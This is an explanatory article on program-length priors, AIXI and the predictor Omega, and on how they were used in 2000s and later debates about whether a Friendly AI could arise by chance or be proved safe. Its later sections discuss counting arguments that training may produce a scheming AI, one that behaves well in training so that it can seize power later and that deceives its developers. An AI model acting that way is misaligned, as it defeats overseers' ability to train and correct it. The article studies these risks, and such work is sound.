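# Program-length priors and the predictor Omega in the Friendly AI debates of the 2000s

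## What are a program-length prior, AIXI and Omega?

A program-length prior is a way of deciding how much to believe each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. Ray Solomonoff published the best-known version in 1964, which people call the Solomonoff prior or, as here, the universal prior. Around 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an imaginary agent that uses this prior to guess what kind of world it is in and then picks the action it expects to bring the most reward. Omega, which comes from the philosophy of choice, is an imagined being that predicts what an agent will do.

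In the 2000s a small circle of writers used these ideas to argue about what a machine far more intelligent than people would do. They asked whether it would be safe by luck, whether it would turn on the people who built it, and whether someone could deter it. Most of their arguments assume that we can learn something about how an agent will act from a weighting of programs.

### Where the argument took place

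Much of the vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term "Friendly AI" for the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition sets no upper limit on how advanced the system can be. A Friendly AI does roughly what a human would call friendly, whatever mechanism produces that behavior, and it need not have anything like a human instinct for friendship. Yudkowsky also ruled out designs that stay safe only because the AI is unintelligent or misinformed, since he expected those to fail in the long term.

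The universal prior had entered these circles a little earlier, through cosmology. In January 1998 the computer engineer Wei Dai started the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. Its topics, listed in *ANNOUNCE* (Dai, 1998), included what prior a person should reasonably hold about which universe they are in. By June Dai had suggested an answer in *possibilities for I and Q* (Dai, 1998), which was to write each moment of an observer's experience as a finite string of bits and give it a probability in proportion to its universal prior. Hutter's theory reached the list in February 2001, in the thread *no need for anthropic reasoning* (2001). Someone had suggested choosing an action by asking what would follow if every copy of you chose the same, and a contributor who signed as "JS" replied that this reminded them of Hutter's recent report.

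People mostly discussed building and controlling such machines elsewhere. The SL4 mailing list was running by April 2001, when Arctic Fox (2001), a pseudonymous poster, recommended its archive to anyone curious about "seed AI", meaning an AI that improves itself. The AGI list (for "artificial general intelligence") shared some of its members. Hibbard (2006), arguing with Yudkowsky about whether training by reward and example has a general flaw, sent the same message to SL4, the AGI list and two other lists. Yudkowsky later wrote much of his work on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and then on Less Wrong, which opened in February 2009. Many of the same people wrote in all these places. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows Dai on the everything-list from 1998 to 2010, on SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and on Less Wrong from 2009. Most of what they wrote is short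 and informal, and readers often have to supply the mathematics to check whether an argument works.

### Programs and their lengths

Here, a program is a finite string of zeros and ones that a machine reads and carries out. A universal machine can run any program. Given a description of another computer, followed by that computer's input, it prints what the other computer would have printed. The standard model uses tapes. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) describes a version with one input tape, one or more work tapes for scratch calculations, and an output tape that the machine writes in one direction only, so it cannot change a symbol once it is written.

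The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. In *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, Hutter (2006) contrasts a string of one million ones, which a few words describe completely, with a random string, whose shortest description spells it out bit by bit. Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine is also given y. The negative of a photograph might take a million bits to describe from scratch, but only a short instruction to flip the colours if the machine already has the photograph.

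No program can compute K(x) for every x. You can run more and more programs and record the length of the shortest one so far that prints x. This estimate will fall towards the true value, but there is no general way to know when it has got there.

By convention, no complete program may be the beginning of another. This rule ensures that the sum of 2^(-K(x)) over every possible x is at most 1. Without it, the sum could be infinite and the values could not serve as probabilities.

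### The universal prior

Solomonoff's proposal reconciles two old principles for choosing explanations. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace one to Epicurus, who held that we should never discard a theory that fits the observations, and the other to William of Occam, whose razor is the rule that we should keep only the simplest. The universal prior keeps every theory but gives the complicated ones very little weight.

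To define it, imagine a universal machine whose input tape carries the results of fair coin flips. M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. Since any particular string of n bits comes up with probability 2^(-n), this works out as

M(x) = Σ 2^(-ℓ(p)), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p. The word "minimal" prevents double counting. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* explains it as the part of the input that the machine has read at the moment it writes the last bit of x. Whatever lies further along the tape played no part in producing x, so changing it does not make a new program. These programs need not ever halt.

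To predict, you divide. The probability that y follows x is M(xy)/M(x), which is the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs that go on to print y. (The shares for "next bit 0" and "next bit 1" add up to slightly less than one, because some programs print x and then stop, or run on forever without printing anything more. Rescaling takes care of this.)

Suppose two hypotheses, A and B, fit the data so far equally well, and the shortest program for A is 200 bits long while the shortest for B is 210. Their weights are 2^(-200) and 2^(-210), so the odds are 2^10, or 1,024, to 1 in favour of A. If there are no other hypotheses, A has a probability of about 99.9 per cent. Further data that both predict equally well don't change the odds, but data they predict differently can change them quickly. If B correctly predicts each of the next ten bits with certainty, while A gives each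 bit a probability of one half, then A gives the whole run a probability of only 1 in 1,024, and the two hypotheses become equally probable.

A ten-bit difference in program length therefore counts as much as ten observations that each double the odds. The prior soon stops mattering when observations are plentiful, but when none are available, as when someone asks whether they are living in a simulation, it can determine the answer almost by itself. The answer then depends heavily on whether the program lengths are right.

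### What the prior guarantees

The best argument for using M is a property called dominance. For any computable predictor ρ, there is a fixed fraction such that M gives every sequence at least that fraction of the probability ρ gives it. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* puts it this way, where c is a constant that does not depend on x:

M(x) ≥ c · 2^(-K(ρ)) · ρ(x)

This holds because the random input tape may begin with a string v that makes the machine imitate ρ, using the coin flips after v as its source of randomness. The tape begins with v with probability 2^(-ℓ(v)), and the machine's output then follows ρ exactly. Other programs can only add to the total, so M(x) is at least 2^(-ℓ(v))ρ(x).

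Dominance turns into a promise about prediction once we have a way of keeping score. The usual one is the log score. A predictor that gave probability 1/2 to the symbol that came up pays 1 bit, one that gave it 1/4 pays 2 bits, and one that was certain and right pays nothing. Because the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, the total bill for a sequence x is -log2 of the probability that the predictor gave to x. Taking logarithms of the inequality above gives

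(total loss of M on x) ≤ (total loss of ρ on x) + K(ρ) + a constant.

So the universal predictor's total loss over a sequence exceeds that of any computable rival by at most about the rival's complexity in bits. If the rival has a 1,000-bit program and the sequence runs to a million symbols, the extra loss averages at most about a thousandth of a bit per symbol. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) applies the same argument, with the true source of the data as the rival. The bound holds for every finite sequence the source could produce, so it also holds on average, and the extra loss per symbol shrinks to zero as observations accumulate.

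Hutter argues that a different prior essentially could not do better. Any other prior that a short program can compute gives a bound that is at best the same, up to a constant, and a counting argument shows that for most sources the number of unavoidable errors is proportional to the source's complexity. In his version of the bound, the expected loss relative to the true source μ is at most K(μ) bits.

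This is an impressive result, but it doesn't limit when the errors happen. A bound of 1,000 bits allows a hundred occasions on which the predictor gave odds of more than a thousand to one against what then happened. The theorem doesn't guarantee that those occasions come early, or that none come at moments that matter. The bound also covers only rivals that some program can compute, and people disagree about what follows if the world is not computable.

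M, like K, is uncomputable, so any real system must use an approximation, and the guarantee then becomes much weaker. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers predictors that differ from the ideal one by a small amount η, averaged over data drawn from the universal prior. On a source of complexity K, the error of such a predictor can grow in proportion to η · 2^K, while the ideal predictor's extra loss stays around K. The proof picks an n-bit string to which M assigns probability at most 2^(-n), and uses a source that produces that string followed by zeros forever. An approximation can predict very badly after the string, but this adds little to the average error because the string is so improbable under M. A predictor that is close to the universal prior on average may therefore be far from it in a particular complicated world, such as ours.

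### The choice of machine

Everything so far depends on the choice of universal machine, and there are infinitely many. A program that is short on one may be long on another, but the invariance theorem limits how much this changes complexity. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x, the complexity of x on U differs from its complexity on V by at most c bits. This is because U can run any of V's programs by adding an interpreter for them, and the interpreter's length does not depend on x.

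The theorem does not specify how large c is. Hutter assumes that it is of reasonable size for reasonable machines, and he adds, with some humour, that 100 counts as reasonable, and perhaps even 2^30, but not 2^500. This assumption is acceptable for his purposes, because when a predictor faces an endless stream of data, its loss per symbol goes to zero however large c is.

The choice of machine can decide a single comparison between two hypotheses, because a difference of 100 bits multiplies the odds by about 10^30. In the example above, A beat B by 10 bits, but another machine with a built-in instruction for most of B could put B ahead, and neither machine is wrong. The invariance theorem therefore supports claims about the long run, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that one scenario is more probable than another because it sounds simpler to describe. (For an agent that acts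 on the prior, a badly chosen machine can also do lasting harm.) An argument from program length needs either a difference in length too large for any sensible machine to reverse or some reason to prefer a particular machine.

### AIXI

Solomonoff's theory is about predicting a sequence that the predictor cannot affect. AIXI is an attempt to extend it to an agent whose actions change what comes next. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the agent and its environment as two machines that exchange symbols in cycles. In cycle k, the agent sends an action a_k, and the environment sends back an observation o_k and a numerical reward r_k. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime of m cycles.

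If the agent knew the true probabilities of the environment's responses, this would be ordinary decision theory, and merely a very long calculation. AIXI does not know them, so it puts the universal prior in their place. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent as one formula:

```
a_k := argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} ... max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + ... + r_m] · W

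where W = Σ 2^(-ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q
          with U(q, a_1...a_m) = o_1 r_1 ... o_m r_m
```

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each q is a program for a possible environment, and W is the combined weight of all the programs that, given this series of actions, would return exactly this series of observations and rewards. Programs that contradict what AIXI has already seen contribute nothing, which is how it learns. The bracket is the total reward from now until the end. The sums and maximums alternate backwards through time to the present action. Each sum averages over what the environment might send, and each maximum selects the agent's best action at that step. AIXI therefore picks the action with the highest expected future reward, giving simpler environments more weight and expecting to keep choosing well.

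AIXI's choice depends on both the prior and the reward each environment gives for each action. Say two environment programs fit AIXI's history, only one cycle remains, and the second program is 3 bits longer than the first, so their weights are 8 to 1. In the first environment, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right gives 0. In the second, the left gives 0 and the right gives 10. Left scores 8 × 1 = 8 and right scores 1 × 10 = 10, so AIXI presses the right button, although it assigns the first environment eight times the probability of the second.

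AIXI is uncomputable because its formula sums over all programs, and no general procedure can determine which of them will ever respond. Hutter therefore defined a bounded version, AIXI-tl, which limits running time to t and program length to l. The programs in AIXI's formula are candidate environments, whereas those AIXI-tl considers are candidate agents. Each takes the history as input and outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will get. Before the first cycle, AIXI-tl searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their reward. In each cycle, it runs each remaining program for up to t steps and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest estimate.

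The resulting agent is at least as good, by this standard of provable claims, as any other agent within the same limits that comes with a short enough proof. Hutter acknowledges that it needs computing time of the order of t · 2^l in each cycle. If l is only 100 bits, the factor 2^l is above 10^30. Practical programs based on similar ideas take much rougher shortcuts, and Hutter reports that one of them learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

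The guarantee about prediction does not carry over to AIXI's actions, because an agent that predicts almost perfectly does not necessarily act almost perfectly. Hutter himself gives two counterexamples. In one, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0, and nothing beforehand indicates which action leads where. A predictor that starts out undecided between the two possibilities loses only one bit, since the first reward reveals which one is true, but by then the agent may already be stuck in hell.

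The other counterexample works like a combination lock, where one action out of a huge number earns a reward and the rest earn nothing. With 2^20 combinations, it takes about 20 bits to describe the right one. The total prediction loss is also about 20 bits, because "this try will probably fail" is nearly always a good forecast. Yet any agent may need more than a million tries to open the lock. A bound on the agent's mistakes that depends only on the environment's complexity K therefore can't be much better than 2^K, whereas the predictor's bound was K.

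Accurate prediction also doesn't guarantee good action. AIXI's forecasts converge to the truth for the course of action it actually takes, but they need not converge for actions it never tries, and it would need those forecasts to discover that it has been making a mistake. Hutter does prove that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Many agents could meet that standard and still do badly in the environment they are actually in.

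### Omega

In Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Omega is a superintelligence from another galaxy that has correctly predicted people's choices in all 100 observed cases. The post discusses Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle in which the contents of a box depend on such a prediction. Other writers then used Omega in their own puzzles, usually expecting readers to assume that it is accurate and honest.

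The predictor Omega is unrelated to Chaitin's number, which is also called Omega and written Ω. Chaitin's number is the probability that a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips eventually halts, which equals the sum of 2^(-ℓ(p)) over every program p that halts. Gregory Chaitin's *The Halting Probability Omega* explains that anyone who knew the number's first N bits could work out which programs of up to N bits ever halt, and that calculating those bits takes an N-bit program. The two Omegas are easy to confuse in this literature because Chaitin's number uses the same weights as the universal prior, and Hutter discusses it in his paper on AIXI, calling it the "number of wisdom".

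The predictor Omega, however, does not fit easily with AIXI's definition. In Hutter's set-up, the agent and the environment each have a work tape that the other cannot read. The agent sends only actions to the environment, and the environment sends only perceptions back. Omega is part of the environment, but it in effect reads the agent's tape before the agent acts.

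## Does program length show that a Friendly AI will not arise by accident?

Yudkowsky's argument against trusting to luck uses only one rule from the universal prior, that each extra bit halves a program's weight. It does not use AIXI or Omega. He made the argument on the AGI list in 2003 to Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building a system called Novamente. Goertzel expected to learn how to make an AI moral by experimenting with early versions, and he was willing to find out along the way whether he needed a systematic theory. Yudkowsky thought the experiments could mislead Goertzel, because the AI might appear to learn morality as its programmers expected and then, once it was far more intelligent than they were, do something that wiped out humanity as a side effect.

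Might the programmers simply get lucky? Yudkowsky's answer was that a moral AI must contain a "critical string", a particular piece of program, and that this string is too long to turn up by chance. He allowed two other ways to get it. Someone could transfer it from existing humans, or could recreate the conditions of human evolution with a precision that he considered infeasible. Written out as premises, the argument is:

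1. Human values are complex. No short program specifies what people would call a good outcome.
2. Unless someone deliberately gives an AI particular goals, its goals are in effect a random draw from the possible programs.
3. Apart from copying the string from humans or repeating their evolution, chance is the only way to get it.

If all this is right, a moral AI has a negligible chance of appearing unless somebody knows how to put the string there. Yudkowsky did not number his premises, and he only implied the random draw by using the word "chance".

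### The arithmetic of luck

Suppose a coin flip sets each of the string's n bits. The chance of getting them all right is 2^(-n). For 20 bits, that is about one in a million. For 1,000 bits, only 125 characters of plain text, it is about one in 10^301.

Repeated tries help very little. With 2^k independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 2^k × 2^(-n), or 2^(-(n-k)), so doubling the number of tries shortens the problem by only one bit. A billion separate AI projects (about 2^30) would reduce a 1,000-bit problem to a 970-bit problem.

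Having many acceptable strings helps more. If 2^m of the possible n-bit strings are acceptable, the chance per try rises to 2^(-(n-m)). Yudkowsky considered an AI that doesn't kill us but leaves us wishing for a billion years that we had written the program a little differently. He agreed that more strings, and shorter ones, would produce such an AI, but judged them still too long to occur by accident.

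"Long" has to mean high Kolmogorov complexity here, and human values might have a shorter description than they seem to. A program could run the laws of physics from the beginning, let evolution produce people, and then specify where in the result to find them. It would need an absurd amount of computing, plus however many bits it takes to locate us.

Goertzel agreed that the problem was deep, but not that Yudkowsky's published writings had shown that an AI had no significant chance of turning out well by accident. He had also read nothing that led to even a rough, intuitive estimate of the probability of the silent catastrophe. Yudkowsky conceded that he had not published the case. His conclusion came from a theory that he had not written down and that would take a book to explain, and he asked Goertzel to weigh it as he might weigh an expert's word in an unfamiliar field. As a sample of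 that expertise, he challenged Goertzel to spot what would go wrong with AIXI. He did not expect a formal proof either, because the catastrophe depends on which mistakes people tend to make, and because complexity limits what can be proved about programs.

Goertzel's complaint was fair. The formula gives a probability only with values for n and m, and Yudkowsky supplied neither. The easiest figure to find is the size of the human genome, about six billion bits. It puts a loose upper limit on how much information evolution can have written into our values, but the argument depends on a lower limit.

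### Is the string really that long?

Yudkowsky defended the first premise most fully in his January 2009 post *Value is Fragile*. He asked readers to imagine a mind that has almost all of human morality but lacks boredom, our wish not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find the single best experience and replay it forever. He argued that human value has several parts like boredom, and that losing just one of them would make the future nearly worthless.

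This is really an argument about m. If nearly every part is essential, few strings are acceptable, and one that is almost right is about as bad as one that is far off. I find no count of bits in that thought experiment. The example also fits only an AI that takes full control of the future and never lets anyone correct it.

 A system that does limited tasks and stops when people tell it to might need a far shorter string.

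The premise about a random draw is weaker still. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, complained that he could not find a clear statement of the argument, so he wrote one himself. In his version, an AI without a provably Friendly design would probably improve itself very quickly and end up with an architecture "drawn from the vast majority of mind-architectures" that don't suit human values well enough for people to survive. He thought the argument made sense given its premises, but he did not accept them.

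Engineers do not choose designs at random. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives a comparison he first heard from Ben Garfinkel: most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but it would be silly to conclude that nobody can build one. Anyone defending the argument has to explain why engineers will choose badly.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) partly rescues the argument by proving that no short program can create information about a string from nothing, even if it uses randomness. Cleverness and search alone therefore don't get around the arithmetic. Engineers who gave an AI no information about humans, directly or indirectly, would leave its agreement with human values to luck. But engineers are human, and they can give an AI nearly everything people have written down.

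### Copying instead of guessing

The relevant quantity is then the conditional complexity of human values, given people and their records. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate conditional complexity with *Hamlet*. Writing out the whole play takes more than a million bits. If the reader has an internet connection, a one-line download command is enough. If the reader already knows the play, the words "Text of Hamlet" will do, which take up 112 bits at eight bits per character.

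An AI that learns from people might need only a similarly short pointer, such as "do what these people would want". The critical string could be enormous and still be easy to copy. Yudkowsky's exception for transferring the string from humans then covers much more than it seemed to in 2003, because a system trained on human writing and human feedback constantly receives such a transfer, even if its designers have no theory of morality.

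The standard reply is that writing the correct pointer is the hard part. A superintelligence may well understand what people value, perhaps better than they do, without acting on it. Its goals grow out of what its builders put in at the start, when neither they nor the AI could define "what these people would want" exactly. The AI could tell its builders the right code only after they had finished building it.

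Program length makes this reply more exact. *Hamlet* has an agreed name and text, but the records have no single entry for human values. They also contain what people say they want, what they reward, what they regret and what they would approve of if deceived, and pointers to these may be just as short as a pointer to human values. If the right pointer takes 50 bits, up to 2^50 strings have the same length, and picking one at random succeeds about once in 10^15 tries.

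Copying therefore removes most of the bits, but a choice is still necessary. Someone who can test and correct what they build can manage 50 bits, but would still have difficulty with wrong pointers that produce the right behaviour in every test.

### Counting goals in trained networks

Today's developers mostly train AI systems instead of writing out their goals, so the argument has changed. In the general form given by a May 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The space is now the set of neural networks that do well in training.

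Carlsmith applies this to "scheming", in which an AI performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a network for collecting gold coins. A network that isn't scheming has to want something close to what they reward, such as the coins or the reward itself. A schemer can want paperclips, staples or happiness over the long run, because behaving well now serves any of these goals by protecting it from modification. According to the argument, training will probably produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.

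Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a capable, goal-directed AI that developers train with standard methods, but he does not trust the strict counting argument. If you don't know whether Bob prefers Mexican or Chinese food, the fact that his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one is only weak evidence of where he ate. Carlsmith relies instead on a "hazy" version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

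Carlsmith's arithmetic is a useful correction to the 2003 argument. If there were 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal, blind guessing would need about 2^100 tries to find one that wasn't scheming. But networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which makes small adjustments that each improve performance. If each step rules out half of the remaining goals, 100 steps are enough, and as he understands it, a very large training run may have more than a million.

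However, a step can rule out a goal only if the goal makes some difference to training, and a perfect schemer gives the same answers as an honest network. Carlsmith mainly hopes that the schemer needs extra reasoning to produce them, since it has to work out that it should play along and keep checking whether the time has come to stop. He guesses that this disadvantage outweighs whatever a schemer gains from having a simpler goal.

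Suppose a network already understands 2^50 concepts, any of which could become its goal. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own label, so a simpler goal saves roughly 50 bits at most. Carlsmith allows one parameter per bit and calculates that this is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network. Under a program-length prior, however, a 50-bit saving multiplies the odds by about 10^15. Whether the saving matters depends on how training treats simplicity. It would be decisive if training weighted networks as Solomonoff weighted programs, but trivial if simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other work, as Carlsmith finds most plausible.

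### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject counting arguments in general because they would also prove that neural networks cannot learn. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. Of all the functions that get the 992 right, almost all give wrong answers elsewhere, and the fraction that gets even half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. The network learned to generalise, even though a counting argument would imply that it should have memorised its examples and failed on everything else.

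Networks that generalise badly can be built. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to score almost perfectly on the training data and no better than chance on new data. The settings of these networks are close to those of good ones, yet ordinary training does not produce them. Belrose and Pope conclude that having no reason to favour one outcome does not justify treating all outcomes as equally likely. They put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

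The best reply in the discussion under their essay is that they counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's settings, and many different settings can compute the same function. In a toy network with 100 bits of settings, if function A fixes 20 bits and leaves the other 80 free, 2^80 settings compute it. If function B fixes 30, only 2^70 do. Choosing settings at random then favours A by 1,024 to 1, exactly as a program-length prior would. In this model, counting settings is the same as preferring short programs, and it can favour a simple rule for addition over memorised answers.

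The example refutes the argument from a uniform count of functions, but not the argument from a count of settings. This does not show that counting settings favours schemers. One critic in the discussion asked what counting adds once everything has a weight. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is near 0.6. Defenders answered that, under any reasonable measure they could think of, most of the weight still falls on goals people would not want, but nobody in the exchange calculated this weight.

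The critic could also cite an experiment. Researchers trained a program on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in about two per cent of the training games fixed this. Astronomically many stranger rules also fitted the new games, but training did not find them. The defenders reply that this program could not scheme. With an AI that can, we might learn nothing about its goals by moving the coin, since almost any long-term goal would give it a reason to fetch the coin wherever it was.

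### Does training favour short programs?

The dispute therefore depends on a question about real networks that research from 2025 and 2026 only partly answers. Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks with random settings are much more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones. The probabilities roughly follow 2^(-K). They estimated K, which is uncomputable, with a standard file-compression method. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) casts doubt on how much this shows about Solomonoff's theory. Any predictor that we can run corresponds to some computable measure of description length, so favouring functions that are simple by one compressor's measure doesn't show that a network favours short programs in general.

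Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a more direct link for one kind of network. Developers commonly use weight decay, which pushes a network's weights towards zero during training. The proof covers transformers (the usual design for language models) that apply the same layer repeatedly and can therefore run any program. When their weights are stored at a fixed precision, the smallest total weight size needed to compute a function f approaches K(f)/log2 K(f), in suitable units, as f becomes more complex.

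The logarithm arises because a non-zero weight carries information mainly through its position. Choosing one of N positions takes log2 N bits, so a program of about a million bits fits into roughly 50,000 well-placed weights. Making the weights as small as possible is therefore nearly the same as finding the shortest program.

But Musat's theorem concerns the best possible network, which real training may never find. His preliminary results on random weights also discourage the hope of finding the universal prior inside a network. As networks with independently drawn weights get wider, either almost none of them have small weights or almost none ever output anything.

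A different approach asks when learning will settle for a simple solution that is slightly wrong. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare a simple, misaligned solution with a complex, aligned one. They use a result from Bayesian statistics in which, after n training examples, the log odds in favour of the simple solution are approximately

(complexity gap) × log n − (accuracy gap) × n.

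Here complexity measures how precisely a solution constrains the network's weights, not program length. If the complexity gap is 100 and the simpler solution does worse by 0.01 per example, the formula favours the simpler solution until about 117,000 examples and the more accurate one after that. If the two do equally well in training, more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for the simpler one. A perfect schemer would do as well in training as an honest network, so the formula would favour whichever of the two is simpler, which could be the honest one.

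Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, but they cite an experiment in which small transformers behaved similarly. During training, the networks first approached a simple solution that generalised, and later moved to a more complex one that memorised the training problems.

Ebtekar and colleagues think that modern networks may approximate universal induction, but they leave open whether the known biases extend to all short programs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly describes the route to an AI that deliberately deceives its developers in pursuit of its own goals as ranging "from very unlikely to plausible", depending partly on these biases.

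Even a proven bias towards short programs would not show which goals a network will pursue. Carlsmith points out that a preference for simplicity may help a network predict the world because patterns in the world are often simple. But there is usually no true goal for a simple guess to match. A network could learn short, accurate descriptions of everything people care about, and we still could not infer from their length which of those things it will pursue.

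## Does complexity limit what can be proved about an AI's behaviour?

Even if a program's length does not reveal its goals, someone could still read the program. Yudkowsky hoped for a design that people could prove friendly, both in its first version and in every later version the AI made of itself. In 2006 Shane Legg, a doctoral student of Hutter's who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued that such a proof is mathematically impossible. He started from theorems about prediction, and the dispute is over how much they imply about goals.

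Legg's argument is about the limits of proof, which is one of three ways to learn what a program will do. Take a program that starts at 1, keeps adding 2 and prints each result. Running it for a million steps shows exactly what it has printed so far but guarantees nothing about later steps. You can also prove from its code that it will never print an even number, because an odd number plus two is odd. The proof covers every step without running the program. If you have only the output 1, 3, 5, 7, you can use the universal prior to weigh the programs that might have produced it. Some print 9 next, while a program that lists 1 and then the odd primes prints 11. The prior gives you odds on each, and it is the only one of the three methods that works without the program.

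### A sequence that defeats any predictor

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) considered programs that read a string of bits and predict the next one. The bits come from an infinite sequence that is the output of some program. A predictor must always give an answer, but there is no limit on how long it can take. It has learned a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point, even if nobody can tell when that point has been reached.

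No predictor learns them all. To defeat one, run it and make the next bit the opposite of its guess. Suppose a predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie:

| Bits so far | Predictor's guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is 101010..., a simple pattern, yet the predictor gets every bit wrong. A better predictor might guess 0 twice and then always repeat the bit from two places back. It learns 101010... easily, but taking the opposite of each of its guesses produces 11001100..., and it gets every bit of that wrong. The same method works against predictors that give probabilities. If each bit is the one the predictor considers less likely, the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

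A program for the defeating sequence needs only the predictor's own code and a fixed wrapper that runs it and flips its guesses. Say the wrapper takes 100 bits. A 5,000-bit predictor then fails on some sequence of complexity 5,100 bits or less. It follows that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits must itself be longer than 9,900 bits, since otherwise its defeating sequence would be one of those it is supposed to learn. If P_n is the set of predictors that learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the length theorem is

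if p is in P_n, then K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on n or p.

Predictors almost as short as this do exist. Legg builds one around h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To guess bit k+1, the predictor runs all the programs side by side until h of them have printed k+1 bits, then copies that bit from the first one that agrees with the sequence so far. Eventually only the programs that print forever get that far, and each wrong one is ruled out at its first mistake. Writing down h takes roughly n + 2 log2 n bits, so for n = 1,000 the predictor needs about 1,021 bits plus a constant. No program can calculate h for every n. If one could, the predictor would need to contain only that program and n, which would make it shorter than the length theorem allows.

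Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, so no program can run it and flip its guesses. These limits therefore don't apply to it, and it can have a short definition and still learn every computable sequence.

The length theorem limits real machines less than it might seem. A very short predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a billion random bits followed by zeros forever. Legg also proved that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence whose first n bits take fewer than 2^n steps to compute for every large enough n. Hibbard pointed out in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* that this should include every sequence that anything in our universe can generate. He cites Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10^120 operations in its history, and 2^n passes that figure at about n = 400.

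The problem therefore arises only with sequences that take an absurd amount of computation to produce. But the short predictor also needs an absurd amount of computation. After seeing 200 bits, it has to run about 2^201 programs for up to 2^201 steps each. That could take 2^402 steps, which is also beyond Lloyd's limit. Hibbard left open whether a predictor efficient enough to build could learn everything the universe can produce.

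### The limit on proof

Legg's other main result concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. For any consistent formal system that can express the statement "p is in P_n", there is some level m such that the system cannot prove the statement about any particular predictor p when n is greater than m. The proof follows a method of Chaitin's.

A program could go through every possible proof in order, stop when it finds a proof that some predictor belongs to P_n, for a value of n chosen in advance, and print that predictor. The program must contain the system's rules, the search code and n. If the rules and code take 500 bits and n takes 20, the program is 520 bits long. If its search succeeded for n = 1,000, it would be a complete description of a predictor in P_1000. But by the length theorem, with a 100-bit wrapper, such a predictor must have a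 complexity of more than 900 bits. The search must therefore fail, so no such proof exists. A larger n widens the gap, because going from a thousand to a million adds about a dozen bits to the search program and almost a million to the predictor's minimum complexity.

The bit counts here are invented, but Legg estimated that m would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and machine. His recipe with h works for every n, so we can prove that P_n has members, but we can't prove that any particular program above the limit is one of them. He concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He extended both results to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring a reward.

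Membership of P_n is very demanding, though, because it requires a predictor to learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including those that nothing physical could generate. The theorem does not rule out a proof that a predictor learns every sequence within some limit on computing time, and Legg's result about the short predictor is such a proof.

### From prediction to Friendliness

Legg brought the argument to his blog in 2006, in posts called "Friendly AI is Bunk" and "Unprovability of Friendly AI". People in Yudkowsky's circles read them, and Porter, in *HOW VALUABLE IS SOLMONONOFF INDUCTION FOR REAL WORLD AGI?*, told a mailing list that the first had impressed him. According to Hibbard, Legg offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. An AI has to foresee the results of its actions to bring about good ones reliably, so a proof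 that it would always succeed would also prove that it was a powerful predictor.

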